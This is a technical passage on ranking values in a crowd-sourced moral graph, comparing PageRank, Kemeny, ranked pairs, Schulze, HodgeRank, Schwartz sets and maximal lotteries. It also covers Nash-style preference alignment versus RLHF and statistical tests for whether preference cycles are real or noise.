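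On a graph like the eight-value example, self-loops would in effect make the walker stay at S, because S has no losses and its self-loop is its only outgoing arrow. If all seven arrows have the same margin, S again scores 0.444 at a damping factor of 0.85. A card with no arrows has no wins, so its self-loop has a weight of zero and the walker has no arrow to follow. Todd and Volić avoid this case by assuming that the graph is connected.

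### What the axioms imply

Another way to judge PageRank is by the principles that lead to it. Altman and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Ranking Systems*, present a set of simple axioms and prove that any ranking method that satisfies them must produce the same ranking as PageRank. Anyone who objects to PageRank's rankings therefore has to reject at least one of the axioms.

Two of the axioms are easy to translate into wiser-than graphs. One requires that merging two values leave the ranking of all other values unchanged, provided the two lead to the same wiser values and have no incoming arrows from the same source. That seems reasonable if the two cards express the same value.

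The other axiom is harder to accept. Suppose several equally ranked values all point to one value, which points to the same number of others. Under the axiom, removing the middle value and connecting the two sides directly should not change the ranking of the rest. This treats support that passes through an intermediate value as equal to direct support. Anyone who doubts that "wiser than" carries over along a chain has reason to reject this axiom and the case for PageRank that depends on it.

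The theorem also covers only PageRank without damping on strongly connected graphs. Such a graph has no separate endpoints to rank, so the axioms don't justify any particular rule for S or a damping factor of 0.85.

A different method would also have drawbacks. Altman and Tennenholtz (2008) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations for Ranking Systems* that no general ranking method satisfies two requirements at once. The first, which they call transitivity, is that a value should rank higher if more and higher-ranked values point to it. The second is that the order of two values should depend only on how the values pointing to them rank against one another. A method can satisfy the second requirement together with a weaker version of the first.

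## Other ways to rank values or resolve a cycle

Basic PageRank ignores how strongly people supported each arrow. Voting theorists and statisticians have methods that use the margins, but these methods can rank different values first in the same loop. The example below compares them on a loop in which 20 people judged each link and nobody was unsure.

| Arrow | Wiser | Less wise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
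| A→B | 16 | 4 | 0.6 |
| B→C | 12 | 8 | 0.2 |
| C→A | 11 | 9 | 0.1 |

Whichever value in a cycle a method ranks first, a majority judged another value in the cycle wiser. Any method that picks a single value from the cycle therefore contradicts at least one majority judgment.

### Overruling the weakest majority

Kemeny's rule picks the order of values that contradicts the fewest individual answers. The order C, B, A, from wisest to least wise, contradicts 23 of the 60 answers (4 on the first link, 8 on the second and 11 on the third). The order B, A, C contradicts 25, and the other four orders contradict at least 27, so C comes first.

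The same result comes from finding a *minimum feedback arc set*, the set of arrows with the lowest total weight whose removal leaves no cycle. Here it is the single arrow C→A. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) prove in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that the two problems are equivalent, even when people have compared only some of the pairs. In their version, an arrow's weight is the number of votes for it minus the number against. This can change the result when some arrows have more voters than others. If 60 people had judged C→A and split 33 to 27, its margin would still be 0.1, but its weight would be six, compared with four for B→C. The rule would then remove B→C and put B first.

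Kemeny's rule is also NP-hard to compute, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to keep the running time within a fixed power of the number of values. Checking every order of 85 values is infeasible because the number of orders has 129 digits. But an arrow between two strongly connected components is never part of a cycle, so the search can treat each component separately. A graph with one small cycle, like the one from the 2023 study, would take almost no time.

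*Ranked pairs*, a method by the economist Nicolaus Tideman, adds arrows from strongest to weakest and refuses any that would complete a loop:

1. It accepts A→B, with a margin of 0.6.
2. It accepts B→C, with a margin of 0.2, because the two arrows form a chain.
3. It refuses C→A, with a margin of 0.1, because this arrow would close the loop.

No accepted arrow leaves C, so C comes first, followed by B and A.

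For each pair of values, Markus Schulze's method compares the strongest path in one direction with the strongest path in the other. A path is as strong as its smallest margin.

| Pair | Strongest path one way | Strongest path back | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A→B, 0.6 | B→C→A, 0.1 | B |
| B and C | B→C, 0.2 | C→A→B, 0.1 | C |
| A and C | A→B→C, 0.2 | C→A, 0.1 | C |

In the last row, the indirect case for C is stronger than the direct majority for A, so C ranks above A. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method are fast enough to use on graphs with thousands of values.

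If every link in a single loop has the same number of voters and one link is the weakest, all these methods overrule that link. They can disagree when the numbers of voters differ. With 60 voters on C→A, Kemeny's rule puts B first, but ranked pairs and the Schulze method still put C first because here they compare margins as shares of the voters. The methods can also disagree when several loops overlap. In the original example, they all put C first, but if one person on each of the two weaker links had answered differently, B→C could have a margin of 0.1 and C→A a margin of 0.2, and every method would put B first.

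Overruling the weakest arrow makes sense if one of the three majorities is mistaken and the smallest is the most likely to be wrong. It makes less sense if the loop arose because each step used a different standard, as with the helper who moved between practical help, company and calm. Then all three judgments may be right, and the argument for ranking C above A depends on a chain that nobody endorsed as a whole.

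### Splitting the margins

*HodgeRank*, from the paper by Jiang and colleagues, scores each value so that the difference between two values' scores is close to the margin between them. It minimizes the sum of the squared errors, giving more weight to links that more people judged.

No set of scores can match every margin in a loop. The differences between scores add up to zero around a loop, because it ends at the score where it began, but the margins in the example add up to 0.9. HodgeRank spreads this excess evenly over the three links, which leaves a circular part of 0.3 on each.

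| Arrow | Margin | Part that scores explain | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B→C | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| C→A | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The scores are 0.13 for B, 0.03 for C and −0.17 for A. B comes first even though 12 of the 20 voters judged C wiser than B, because B's large win over A outweighs its small loss to C. Jiang and colleagues show that when everyone has compared every pair, HodgeRank gives the same order as the Borda count, which adds up each option's wins against all the others. BallotRank without damping also puts B first in this loop.

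HodgeRank also measures how reliable the scores are. The squared margins total 0.41 and the squared circular parts total 0.27, so the circular part makes up about 66% of the total. Jiang and colleagues call the size of this remainder a "certificate of reliability". If it is small, the scores summarize the answers fairly, but if it is large, they see no reason to think the scores are more informative than the circular part. By that standard, B's first place in this loop is not very reliable.

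HodgeRank can find a circular part even when there is no cycle. Suppose everyone agrees that B is wiser than A, C is wiser than B, and C is wiser than A. There is no cycle, and all three margins are 1. But the two steps from A to C add up to 2, while the direct margin is only 1, so HodgeRank gives a circular part of 11%.

This method also treats a tie differently from a missing comparison. If the vote between C and A had been tied 10 to 10, there would be no cycle, but B would still come first. If nobody had compared C and A, the scores would fit the other two margins exactly and C would come first.

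HodgeRank can further divide the circular part by the length of the loops. Inconsistency around a triangle is local if people compared all three pairs of values. A loop of four values can't be broken into triangles if nobody compared the values at opposite corners, and Jiang and colleagues call inconsistency around such a loop *harmonic*. One comparison between opposite corners would split the loop into two triangles and make the inconsistency local.

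According to *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015), the local part roughly measures inconsistency among items that rank close together, and the harmonic part roughly measures inconsistency among items that rank far apart. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, gourmets may not agree on how to order hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all may prefer the second group to the first. Similarly, people might disagree about how to rank three ways of listening to a friend in distress but agree that all three are wiser than lecturing her.

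That reading requires a graph with many comparisons. In the Netflix data that Jiang and colleagues discuss, fewer than 0.22% of film pairs lacked a comparison, while more than 97% of value pairs lack one in the 2023 moral graph. If the moral graph's 100 arrows join 100 different pairs of values, it has at least 16 independent loops, ignoring the direction of the arrows, but placing the arrows at random would produce only about two triangles. The institute paired similar cards, which probably created more triangles. Still, much of any inconsistency could be harmonic because nobody made the comparisons that would fill in the loops with triangles.

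Researchers also disagree about what the circular part means. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) treats it as mainly noise and outliers and uses it to find unreliable answers. Jiang and colleagues think it may instead be inherent in the data.

### Answers that keep the disagreement visible

The *Schwartz set*, named after the political scientist Thomas Schwartz, leaves the values in a loop unordered. A group of values is closed if no arrow leaves it. The Schwartz set combines all the closed groups that contain no smaller closed group.

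These groups are exactly the terminal components. The values reachable along arrows from any one member of such a group form a closed group within it. Since the group contains no smaller closed group, they must be the whole group, so every member can reach every other. Conversely, no arrow leaves a terminal component, and no smaller part of it is closed because each member can reach all the others. The algorithm for finding terminal components therefore also finds the Schwartz set.

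In the example, the Schwartz set is A, B and C. The set doesn't depend on margins, so it would be the same if every arrow had 51% support. Reporting all three shows the disagreement but doesn't help a developer who has to choose one.

A *maximal lottery* assigns a probability to each value. A lottery is maximal if, when one value is drawn from it and another from any rival lottery, the first value's margin over the second is on average zero or more. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Germain Kreweras and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn.

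In the example, two rivals are enough to determine the probabilities:

- If the rival always plays B, the lottery wins by 0.2 when it draws C and loses by 0.6 when it draws A. To break even, C must be three times as likely as A.
- If the rival always plays A, the lottery wins by 0.6 when it draws B and loses by 0.1 when it draws C. To break even, C must be six times as likely as B.

The probabilities are therefore 2/9 for A, 1/9 for B and 6/9 for C. A rival that always plays C also breaks even.

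These probabilities don't measure how much support each value has. In a loop of three, each value's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If more people judged B wiser than A, raising B's margin over A from 0.6 to 0.9, B's probability would fall from 11% to 8% and C's would rise from 67% to 75%.

A developer could use C in two-thirds of the relevant conversations and A or B in the rest. No value would then be excluded, but two people in the same distress could get different advice by chance. The developer could instead publish the probabilities to describe the disagreement, without acting on them. Either way, the wording of the cards matters. Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact copy of an option doesn't affect a maximal lottery, but adding a near-copy can, however close it is.

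### Lotteries for model answers

Recent research uses the same idea to train language models on people's preferences between answers. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model that scores each answer, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, barring ties, scores can match the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

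*Nash learning from human feedback*, a method from Google DeepMind, doesn't use scores. It sets up a game between two language models, where the goal is to produce the answer that people are more likely to prefer. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing its behavior alone. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

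They tested this on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, which had to name red, blue or green as its favorite color. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an artificial population whose preferences formed a cycle like Condorcet's. After training with a method from the Nash family, the model named each color about a third of the time. After RLHF, it always named green, although nothing in the population's preferences favored green.

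In another test, two-fifths of the population ranked red first, then green, then blue. The other three-fifths ranked blue first, then red, then green. RLHF chose red, even though a majority ranked blue first, because everyone ranked red above green. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed green, RLHF switched to blue. The Nash method chose blue both times. These experiments show clearly how the methods differ, but choosing among three color words for invented voters is very different from giving real advice.

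Liu and colleagues prove that the Nash solution mixes answers exactly when no single answer beats all the others, and that any such mixture includes at least three answers. If one answer does beat all the others, the model gives only that answer, even when the others form a cycle. The proof assumes a majority preference between every pair, which is rarely true in a wiser-than graph. Suppose C in the example also points to S with a margin of 0.2, and nobody compared S with A or B. S is then the only endpoint, and S alone is a maximal lottery. But an even split between S and B is also a maximal lottery, because S's win over C offsets B's loss to C, and neither S nor B loses any other comparison. Missing comparisons can therefore give weight to a value even though people judged another one wiser.

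Another argument for lotteries concerns how satisfied people are with the result. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about how far a rule that uses only anonymous pairwise choices can fall short of the highest achievable average satisfaction. If the choices follow a standard statistical model, maximal lotteries have essentially the best worst-case guarantee of any such rule. RLHF's guarantee is at least about twice as bad when people's choices respond sharply to differences in satisfaction. But this result doesn't apply directly to value cards, because a vote that someone became wiser doesn't measure the voter's satisfaction.

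*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) criticizes the Nash method as more pessimistic than training on a reward, because it optimizes against the worst possible opponent. The paper proposes starting from one answer and sampling another, favoring answers that people prefer to the current one. This resembles a walk along the arrows of a wiser-than graph more closely than the Nash game does.

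Other researchers are extending the game-based approach. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which are often used to generate images. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a way to seek out informative answers during training. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part, much as HodgeRank does with margins.

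Training usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behavior, which also shifts the equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that one algorithm reaches the original equilibrium without this penalty if some equilibrium gives every option a positive probability. The three-value loop meets this condition, but the eight-value graph from the first section doesn't, because P, Q, R and T each lead to a wiser value and get a probability of zero.

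### Traces of the cycle and separate endpoints

Most of these methods can reveal a cycle, but often only in intermediate results that a published ranking leaves out. The list "C, B, A" looks the same whether it comes from a loop or from a chain that everyone accepts. The last column of the table shows each method's result on the eight-value graph, where no arrow connects S with the loop. The loop's arrows have the margins used above, and every other arrow has a margin of 0.6.

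| Method | Result for the loop | Trace of the cycle | Result for S and the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny, minimum feedback arc set | C, B, A | The arrows it overrules | 420 equally good orders, half with S first and half with C first |
| Ranked pairs | C, B, A | A refused arrow | S and C both unbeaten |
| Schulze | C, B, A | Paths in both directions | S and C both unbeaten |
| HodgeRank | B, C, A | A circular part, which can also appear without a cycle | Scores in the two parts not comparable |
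| Schwartz set | A, B and C | A component with several values | S, A, B and C |
| Maximal lottery | 2/9, 1/9, 6/9 | A mixture, which can also come from separate endpoints | Any split between S and the loop |

None of the methods gives grounds for ranking S against the loop, but software may rank them anyway. A program for Kemeny's rule that prints only one of the 420 best orders hides the fact that the choice among them was arbitrary. HodgeRank software may set the average score in each connected part to zero, which gives S a score of 0.45 and B 0.33. If P, Q and R were three wordings of the same value, merging their cards would lower S to 0.30 and put B ahead. It is safer to rank each connected part separately and ask people to compare the endpoints.

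The Schwartz set is also clearer when its components are listed separately. If S, A, B and C appear in one flat list, a reader could take them for four separate endpoints or one loop of four. Separate lists show that S stands alone and that A, B and C form a loop.

### Leaving ranking altogether

The Meaning Alignment Institute has mentioned four responses that don't try to rank the values in a dispute.

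One way to resolve a cycle is to discard the affected arrows and votes. The Meaning Alignment Institute proposed in August 2023 that its process should openly fail to resolve such disputes and pass them to another mechanism, better suited to negotiations over power. Readers can still learn of the cycle if someone records and publishes the failure. But in the example, discarding the arrows also removes A→B, which 16 of 20 people supported, and turns the loop into three endpoints. It doesn't help with endpoints that were already separate.

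For cycles, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest another response, which is to train separate models for different people. This could work for Condorcet's three groups, each of which has its own favorite. It could also give the supporters of each unconnected endpoint their own model. But a cycle can also arise because different people judged each link, and then there may not be three groups to separate. It would be hard to tell from the 2023 study whether such groups exist, because three answers per person reveal very little about anyone's full ranking.

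Using separate models also gives up the shared answer that the graph was meant to provide. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold. The institute warned in its August 2023 proposal that Republicans and Democrats might each train models to defeat the other side's. Personalized models need not be hostile, but they would remove one reason for building a common moral graph. Someone who saw several models could tell that people differ, but not whether a cycle was the cause.

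An ordinary vote always produces a result, apart from ties. It can also choose between endpoints that the graph doesn't connect, because voters see all the options at once. But it doesn't remove a cycle. If Condorcet's groups made up 40%, 30% and 30% of the voters, the largest group's favorite, C, would win with 40% of the vote, although 60% judged A wiser than C. The result wouldn't show this unless someone published the pairwise votes as well. A vote also counts only people's current views. Klingefjord and colleagues built the graph to avoid this, because they thought choosing popular values would cut off moral learning.

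The last option is to leave the choice to the model, as Klingefjord and colleagues do when they omit an unresolved conflict. This may be the best option for compatible endpoints, such as curiosity and a healthy family environment, since the model's advice can be tailored to the particular child. But nobody can then trace the choice back to people's judgments. Klingefjord and colleagues themselves object to relying on a model's own sense of what is wise, because nobody could know which values it was using or be sure that they weren't just average values or biases from its training data. A parent who got advice based on curiosity couldn't tell whether people had judged it wisest, had ranked it in a cycle, or had never compared it with the alternative.

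## Testing whether a cycle is more than noise

The 2023 study had at most 15 votes per arrow on average, so an arrow can point the wrong way by chance. One wrong arrow can create or hide a cycle, and none of the ranking methods in the last two sections account for such errors.

### How far to trust an arrow

If the population is evenly split on a link and 15 people judge it, a given direction gets ten or more votes 15% of the time, and one direction or the other does so 30% of the time. A 10–5 vote is therefore ordinary even when there is no real majority.

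Suppose A→B, B→C and C→A each have 10 votes out of 15. If every level of support in the population was equally likely before the vote, the chance that a given arrow matches the true majority is 0.895. If the arrows are also independent, the chance that all three match is 0.895 cubed, or about 0.72. With 40 votes out of 60 on each arrow, the same two-thirds share, the chance that all three match is about 0.98.

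These figures favor a cycle because the calculation assumes a 25% chance of one before anyone votes. Three arrows can point in eight combinations of directions, and two of those are cycles. Someone who started at only 5% should put the chance at about 29% after three 10–5 votes and about 91% after three 40–20 votes. With 15 votes per link, the conclusion depends mostly on the starting estimate.

False cycles are also common in small samples. Suppose the population ranks C above B, B above A, and C above A, with 60% support for each. With 15 votes per link, the sampled majorities form a cycle about 17% of the time. With 60 votes per link, this falls to about 4%.

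A cautious researcher could accept a cycle only if every link passes its own test. A link passes if the chance of it getting at least as many votes as it did would be at most 5% if opinion were evenly split. The last column of the table gives the chance that a real cycle passes when two-thirds of people support each link and a separate random sample judges each one.

| Votes per link | Votes needed on every link | Chance that the real cycle passes |
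|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 1% |
| 60 | 37 | 57% |
| 100 | 59 | 88% |

Cycles of Condorcet's kind can't have more than two-thirds support on every link, so with 15 votes per link this test would miss nearly all of them, including the strongest.

### What one cycle in 100 arrows shows

Klingefjord and colleagues describe their graph as coherent, with only one small cycle. Having only one cycle is stronger evidence of coherence if the graph could have had many.

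If the graph's 100 arrows all join different pairs of values, it has at least 16 independent loops, ignoring direction, because 84 arrows are enough to connect 85 values and each of the other 16 closes a loop. If coin flips decided the directions, a triangle would be a cycle one time in four, because two of the eight ways to direct its arrows run all the way round. A four-sided loop would be a cycle one time in eight. The table shows what to expect if coin flips set the directions in 16 loops that share no arrows.

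| Links in each loop | Chance that a loop is a cycle | Expected cycles | Chance of at most one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 4 | 6% |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 2 | 39% |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 1 | 74% |
| 6 | 1 in 32 | 0.5 | 91% |

If the answers were random, finding only one cycle would be unsurprising unless most of the loops were triangles. Real loops share arrows, so a second benchmark is useful. Placing 100 arrows at random among 85 values gives about two triangles and three or four four-sided loops on average. With random directions, about one of these loops would be a cycle, which matches the one small cycle the study found. Random directions would also produce two or three longer cycles on average, though these tend to come in clusters. The lack of longer cycles is therefore better evidence of coherence than the low number of small ones.

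Both benchmarks rest on assumptions that may be false. The count of 100 may include the same pair once for each context. If so, there are fewer distinct pairs, and a graph with 84 or fewer need not contain any loops. The Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier count was only 71 candidate links. Separate graphs for each context would also have fewer loops than the pooled graph. In both cases, one cycle would be even weaker evidence of coherence because there would be fewer chances for a cycle.

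Coin flips may also be the wrong comparison, because the directions GPT-4 chose for the stories may have kept cycles rare. The individual votes would show how many different pairs people judged in each context, how long the loops were, how close the votes were in the one cycle, and how often participants rejected the proposed direction.

### Resampling and shuffling

With the individual votes, a researcher can estimate how stable each cycle and endpoint is by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the original one:

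1. Draw 500 participants at random from the original 500, putting each one back before the next draw. Some people appear several times and others not at all. Keep each person's three answers together.
2. Rebuild the arrows with the same threshold, but without any rule that refuses loops.
3. Find the strongly connected components, and record every cycle and terminal component.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report how often each cycle and terminal component reappears.

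A three-link cycle with 10 of 15 votes on every link would reappear in about 76% of the samples, but one with 8 of 15 on every link would reappear in only about a fifth. Endpoints can be unstable too. If a value's only outgoing arrow has 8 of 15 votes, that arrow disappears in about 40% of the samples, and the value becomes an endpoint.

These percentages measure stability, not the probability that a cycle is real, because each new sample is drawn from the original votes, so any chance pattern in those votes carries over. They also leave out some of the uncertainty, because every sample uses the same cards, stories and pairs, and resampling can't add comparisons that nobody made.

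A simpler measure is the smallest number of people who would have to switch sides to break the cycle. Removing an arrow with 10 votes to 5 takes three people. In the previous section's loop, with votes of 16–4, 12–8 and 11–9, one person switching on the 11–9 arrow is enough, since 10–10 is not a majority. When cycles overlap, the smallest number of switches that breaks them all is the total weight of a minimum feedback arc set, with each arrow weighted by the number of switches it takes to remove it.

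Randomizing the arrows' directions tests whether the graph has any order. The researcher keeps the same pairs, flips a coin for each arrow's direction, counts the cycles and repeats. If the real graph has fewer cycles than nearly all the randomized ones, people's answers were more orderly than coin flips.

This doesn't show whether the remaining cycles are noise, because a graph can be far more orderly than coin flips and still have too many cycles for a single order. To test whether they are noise, the researcher has to assume that people share one order, simulate noisy votes around it, and count the cycles in the simulated graphs. If the real graph has more cycles than nearly all of the simulated ones, noise around a single order is a poor explanation.

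### Counting circular triads

When one person has judged every pair of items, the number of *circular triads*, sets of three items that form a cycle, is a classic measure of consistency. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed it in 1940.

There is no need to check each triad. Let *n* be the number of values and *s_i* the number of values that the person judged less wise than value *i*. A triad without a cycle has exactly one value that wins both of its comparisons, so the number of circular triads is

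```
d = n(n - 1)(n - 2)/6 - [ s1(s1 - 1)/2 + s2(s2 - 1)/2 + ... ]
```

Suppose someone judges S wiser than A, B and C, which form a loop. S has three wins and the others have one each. A triad is non-circular when one value beats the other two, so each pair of wins by the same value gives one non-circular triad. S's three wins make three pairs and the other values make none, which leaves one of the four triads circular, so *d*, the number of circular triads, is 1. Seven values form 35 triads, of which at most 14 can be circular. If coin flips decided every judgment, an average of 8.75 would be.

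Even seven values require 21 judgments per person, and each participant in the 2023 study made only three. Researchers can instead count circular triads in the majority votes, but this is a weak test for cyclic patterns. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and built in two overlapping three-way loops. The count detected the loops in 7.8% of runs, little better than the 5% false alarm rate that researchers usually accept.

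Singh and Davidov's test, which turns HodgeRank's "certificate of reliability" into a formal test, detected cyclicality in 81.8% of simulations. It did better than checking whether each triad is circular because it combines small discrepancies across the whole graph. However, the simulated comparisons had numerical results, like points in a basketball game. Singh and Davidov outline a version for yes-or-no answers but don't consider it fully satisfactory.

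Like HodgeRank's circular part, the test can signal inconsistency even when there is no cycle. It also doesn't show where the inconsistency lies. In all nine National Basketball Association seasons that Singh and Davidov examined, the test rejected the hypothesis that a single set of team scores explained the results, but the teams in cycles changed from season to season. About half of the teams in a cycle one season were in one the next, compared with 39% of the other teams.

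### Evidence for transitivity

A survey with very few votes would rarely find a cycle even if one existed, so failing to find one is not evidence that there is none. To get evidence that there is no cycle, researchers have to assume that there is one and see whether the votes rule it out. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) provides such a test. Weak stochastic transitivity means that if at least half of the answers favor B over A, and at least half favor C over B, then at least half favor C over A.

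The test starts by assuming that transitivity fails for at least one set of three items. For each set of three, it measures how badly the votes fit the closest pattern that violates transitivity. If the lowest result is above 4.23, the researcher can conclude at the 5% level that transitivity holds.

By this formula, three links that agree on an order with two-thirds support would need about 38 votes each. With 15 votes per link, a 12–3 split on every link would be enough, but 11–4 would not. These figures are rough because the threshold of 4.23 is for large samples and Toyoda's simulations start at 100 comparisons per pair. The test also needs the same number of votes on every pair. Toyoda leaves sparse graphs, where many pairs have no votes, to future research.

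### Recent tests on people and language models

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that Regenwetter and colleagues recently found human moral judgments to be transitive. It adapts their research for five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned off. The models chose the worse of two moral violations, such as a breach of loyalty and a breach of fairness. Each model judged all 21 pairs of seven moral principles at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

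In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single order. Coin flips would produce a complete order of seven items only about once in 400 sets, so the choices were far from random. Sampling error alone does not explain the inconsistencies in the other 24 sets, because Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each choice directly from the model. Presentation order clearly contributed to the inconsistencies, since changing which violation came first altered the ranking, or the pattern of failures, in 26 of 30 cases.

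Averaging each model's 12 sets made four of the five models look perfectly transitive, although the averaged rankings didn't match the separate ones. Pooling contexts can therefore hide cycles as well as create them, so anyone testing a moral graph should test both the pooled graph and each context separately.

Wasson and colleagues also tested whether each set could be a mixture of several consistent orders, and only 13 of the 60 sets passed. The test includes the limit described earlier on how much support a cycle can have when nobody holds circular views.

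Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise around a single order could explain inconsistent answers. Seven language models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city was larger, and which isotope had the longer half-life. For nearly every model and task, the answers were more inconsistent than such noise could explain. This was still true when the wording and presentation order were held fixed.

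That study's measure was based on *strong* stochastic transitivity. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) defines this as requiring that, if A is preferred to B and B to C, the preference for A over C is at least as strong as the stronger of the other two. Answers can violate this without forming a majority cycle.

In most cases, a mixture of several orders predicted comparisons outside the fitted data at least as well as a single order did. The same method split people's answers about the runaway car into three orders with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. But a mixture doesn't always reflect different values, since several models also needed one for city populations, where there is a correct answer. One model placed Denver third in two of its orders and 41st in its main one. So a cycle that is more than random noise can still be a consistent mistake.

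Cycles are more common when the options are similar in quality, at least with a capable judge. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older models judge answers from sets of three chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were inconsistent for about 4% of the instructions when the chatbots differed clearly in quality and 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was always between 21% and 23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would give. Averaged over all the instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's judgments of 20 chatbots contained no cycles. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

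The stories in the 2023 study connected similar values, so many of the comparisons may have been close. People's answers can also vary for reasons unrelated to their values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets in which people rated chatbot answers and found that the typical rater was routinely inconsistent across similar prompts. A person's vote on one story may therefore be a noisy measure even of their own view.

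### Which judgments to collect next

The easiest next step is to collect more votes on the cycle that Klingefjord and colleagues found. If it has three links with 15 votes each, raising each link to 60 would take 135 more votes, or 45 participants judging three stories each.

It would be even better to recruit 60 new participants at random and show each of them all three links. The limit of two-thirds support would then apply, and the data would show who accepted the whole loop. Half the participants should read each story in the opposite direction, to separate their judgment from the direction GPT-4 chose. Asking some people the same question again later would show how much their answers vary by chance.

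For the rest of the graph, the most useful new judgments are *closing links*, which compare the two ends of a chain. Singh and Davidov prove that if the compared pairs contain no loops, their test can't detect any inconsistency, however many votes each pair has. More votes on A→B and B→C make both arrows more certain, but only a comparison between A and C can reveal a cycle.

A third comparison can complete a three-way cycle only if the two existing arrows form a chain, such as A to B to C. If A and C both point to B, or B points to both, no answer about A and C can complete one. *LFQA-HP-1M* calls such cases untestable.

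A random graph with 100 arrows and 85 values has more than 100 two-step chains. Collecting 60 votes on each closing link would take about 7,000 answers from about 2,300 participants. A developer could start with 20 chains that end at the values the model will use, which would take 1,200 answers from 400 participants.

Closing links also test the method's underlying assumption that "wiser than" carries over from one link to the next. If people judge C wiser than A, they directly support a step that is now only assumed when PageRank is used. If they judge A wiser than C, the three links form a cycle. If most say that A and C are unrelated concerns, there is no cycle, but "wiser than" still doesn't carry over from A through B to C, so support for B over A shouldn't count as support for C.

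## Signs that people really diverge

More votes can show that a cycle or an extra endpoint is stable, but not what causes it. A stable pattern may still come from pooled contexts, a badly merged card, a missing comparison or an overly persuasive story.

People really diverge if they are well informed and judge the same values in the same context, but endorse upgrades that lead them to different endpoints, and there is no further value that both sides accept as wiser than their own. The endpoints can still be compatible, as curiosity and a healthy family environment are. Nobody can prove that no further value exists, because someone may propose one later, so a finding of real divergence means only that the other explanations have failed so far.

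The checks below run roughly from cheap to expensive. If an early one explains the pattern, the later ones are unnecessary.

### Separate the contexts and reread the cards

Researchers can start by drawing a separate graph for each context, which requires no new participants. In later rounds, they could also ask voters what situation they had in mind, which would reveal differences within a single context label.

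Next, they should reread the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues collected votes only on the cards that remained after the software had merged similar ones. The first search for duplicates compared only the cards' lists of things to attend to, not their titles or summaries. If two groups wrote similar lists but meant them for different people, as with the participant who accepted "Religious Adherence" only for fellow Christians, merging could hide a real divergence. The opposite mistake is to leave two wordings of the same value unmerged. The people who wrote the cards can help catch both mistakes if each side reads the other's endpoint card and says whether it describes the same value as their own.

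### Compare the endpoints directly

The 2023 study compared two endpoints only if a language model happened to pair them. In the eight-value example from the first section, a direct comparison takes three links: S with A, S with B and S with C. Sixty participants who each judge all three would give 60 votes per link. They need all four answers from the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report, because each result has a different explanation:

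- If most people choose the same direction, the graph was only missing an arrow.
- If most answer "unrelated", the endpoints probably reflect different concerns.
- If most are unsure, they may lack information, or the card or story may be unclear. Researchers should rewrite it and ask again.
- If many people choose each direction, the endpoints may be in conflict.

Values that people call unrelated can still require incompatible answers. A developer can check for this by generating an answer from each card and asking the people on each side whether they could accept the other side's answer.

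Some opposed votes are slips. Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data*, report an experiment from the weeks around France's 2022 presidential election. Participants who had to rank the same two policy proposals a second time gave the same order 79% of the time. If everyone had a firm opinion and slipped at random, about 12% of answers would be slips, so even a group in complete agreement would vote about 88 to 12.

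It also matters who is on each side. Suppose 18 people compare S with A, and S is judged wiser by 10 votes to 8. Ten of the voters started from P, Q or R, and the other eight from T. If the first group voted 9–1 for S and the second voted 7–1 for A, that would suggest two camps. Votes of 6–4 for S in the first group and 4–4 in the second would give the same total without suggesting two camps.

### Look for a value above both endpoints

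A balancing value may be a way to do both things at once or, as Klingefjord and colleagues note, a third thing that addresses the underlying issue more directly. People who have lived by both endpoint values seem the best source of proposals, though a language model could add more with little effort.

The new card needs a majority in each group, not just overall. If the two groups are the same size, 70% overall support could mean 70% in both, or 95% in one and 45% in the other. In the second case, the overall majority depends on one group's strong support.

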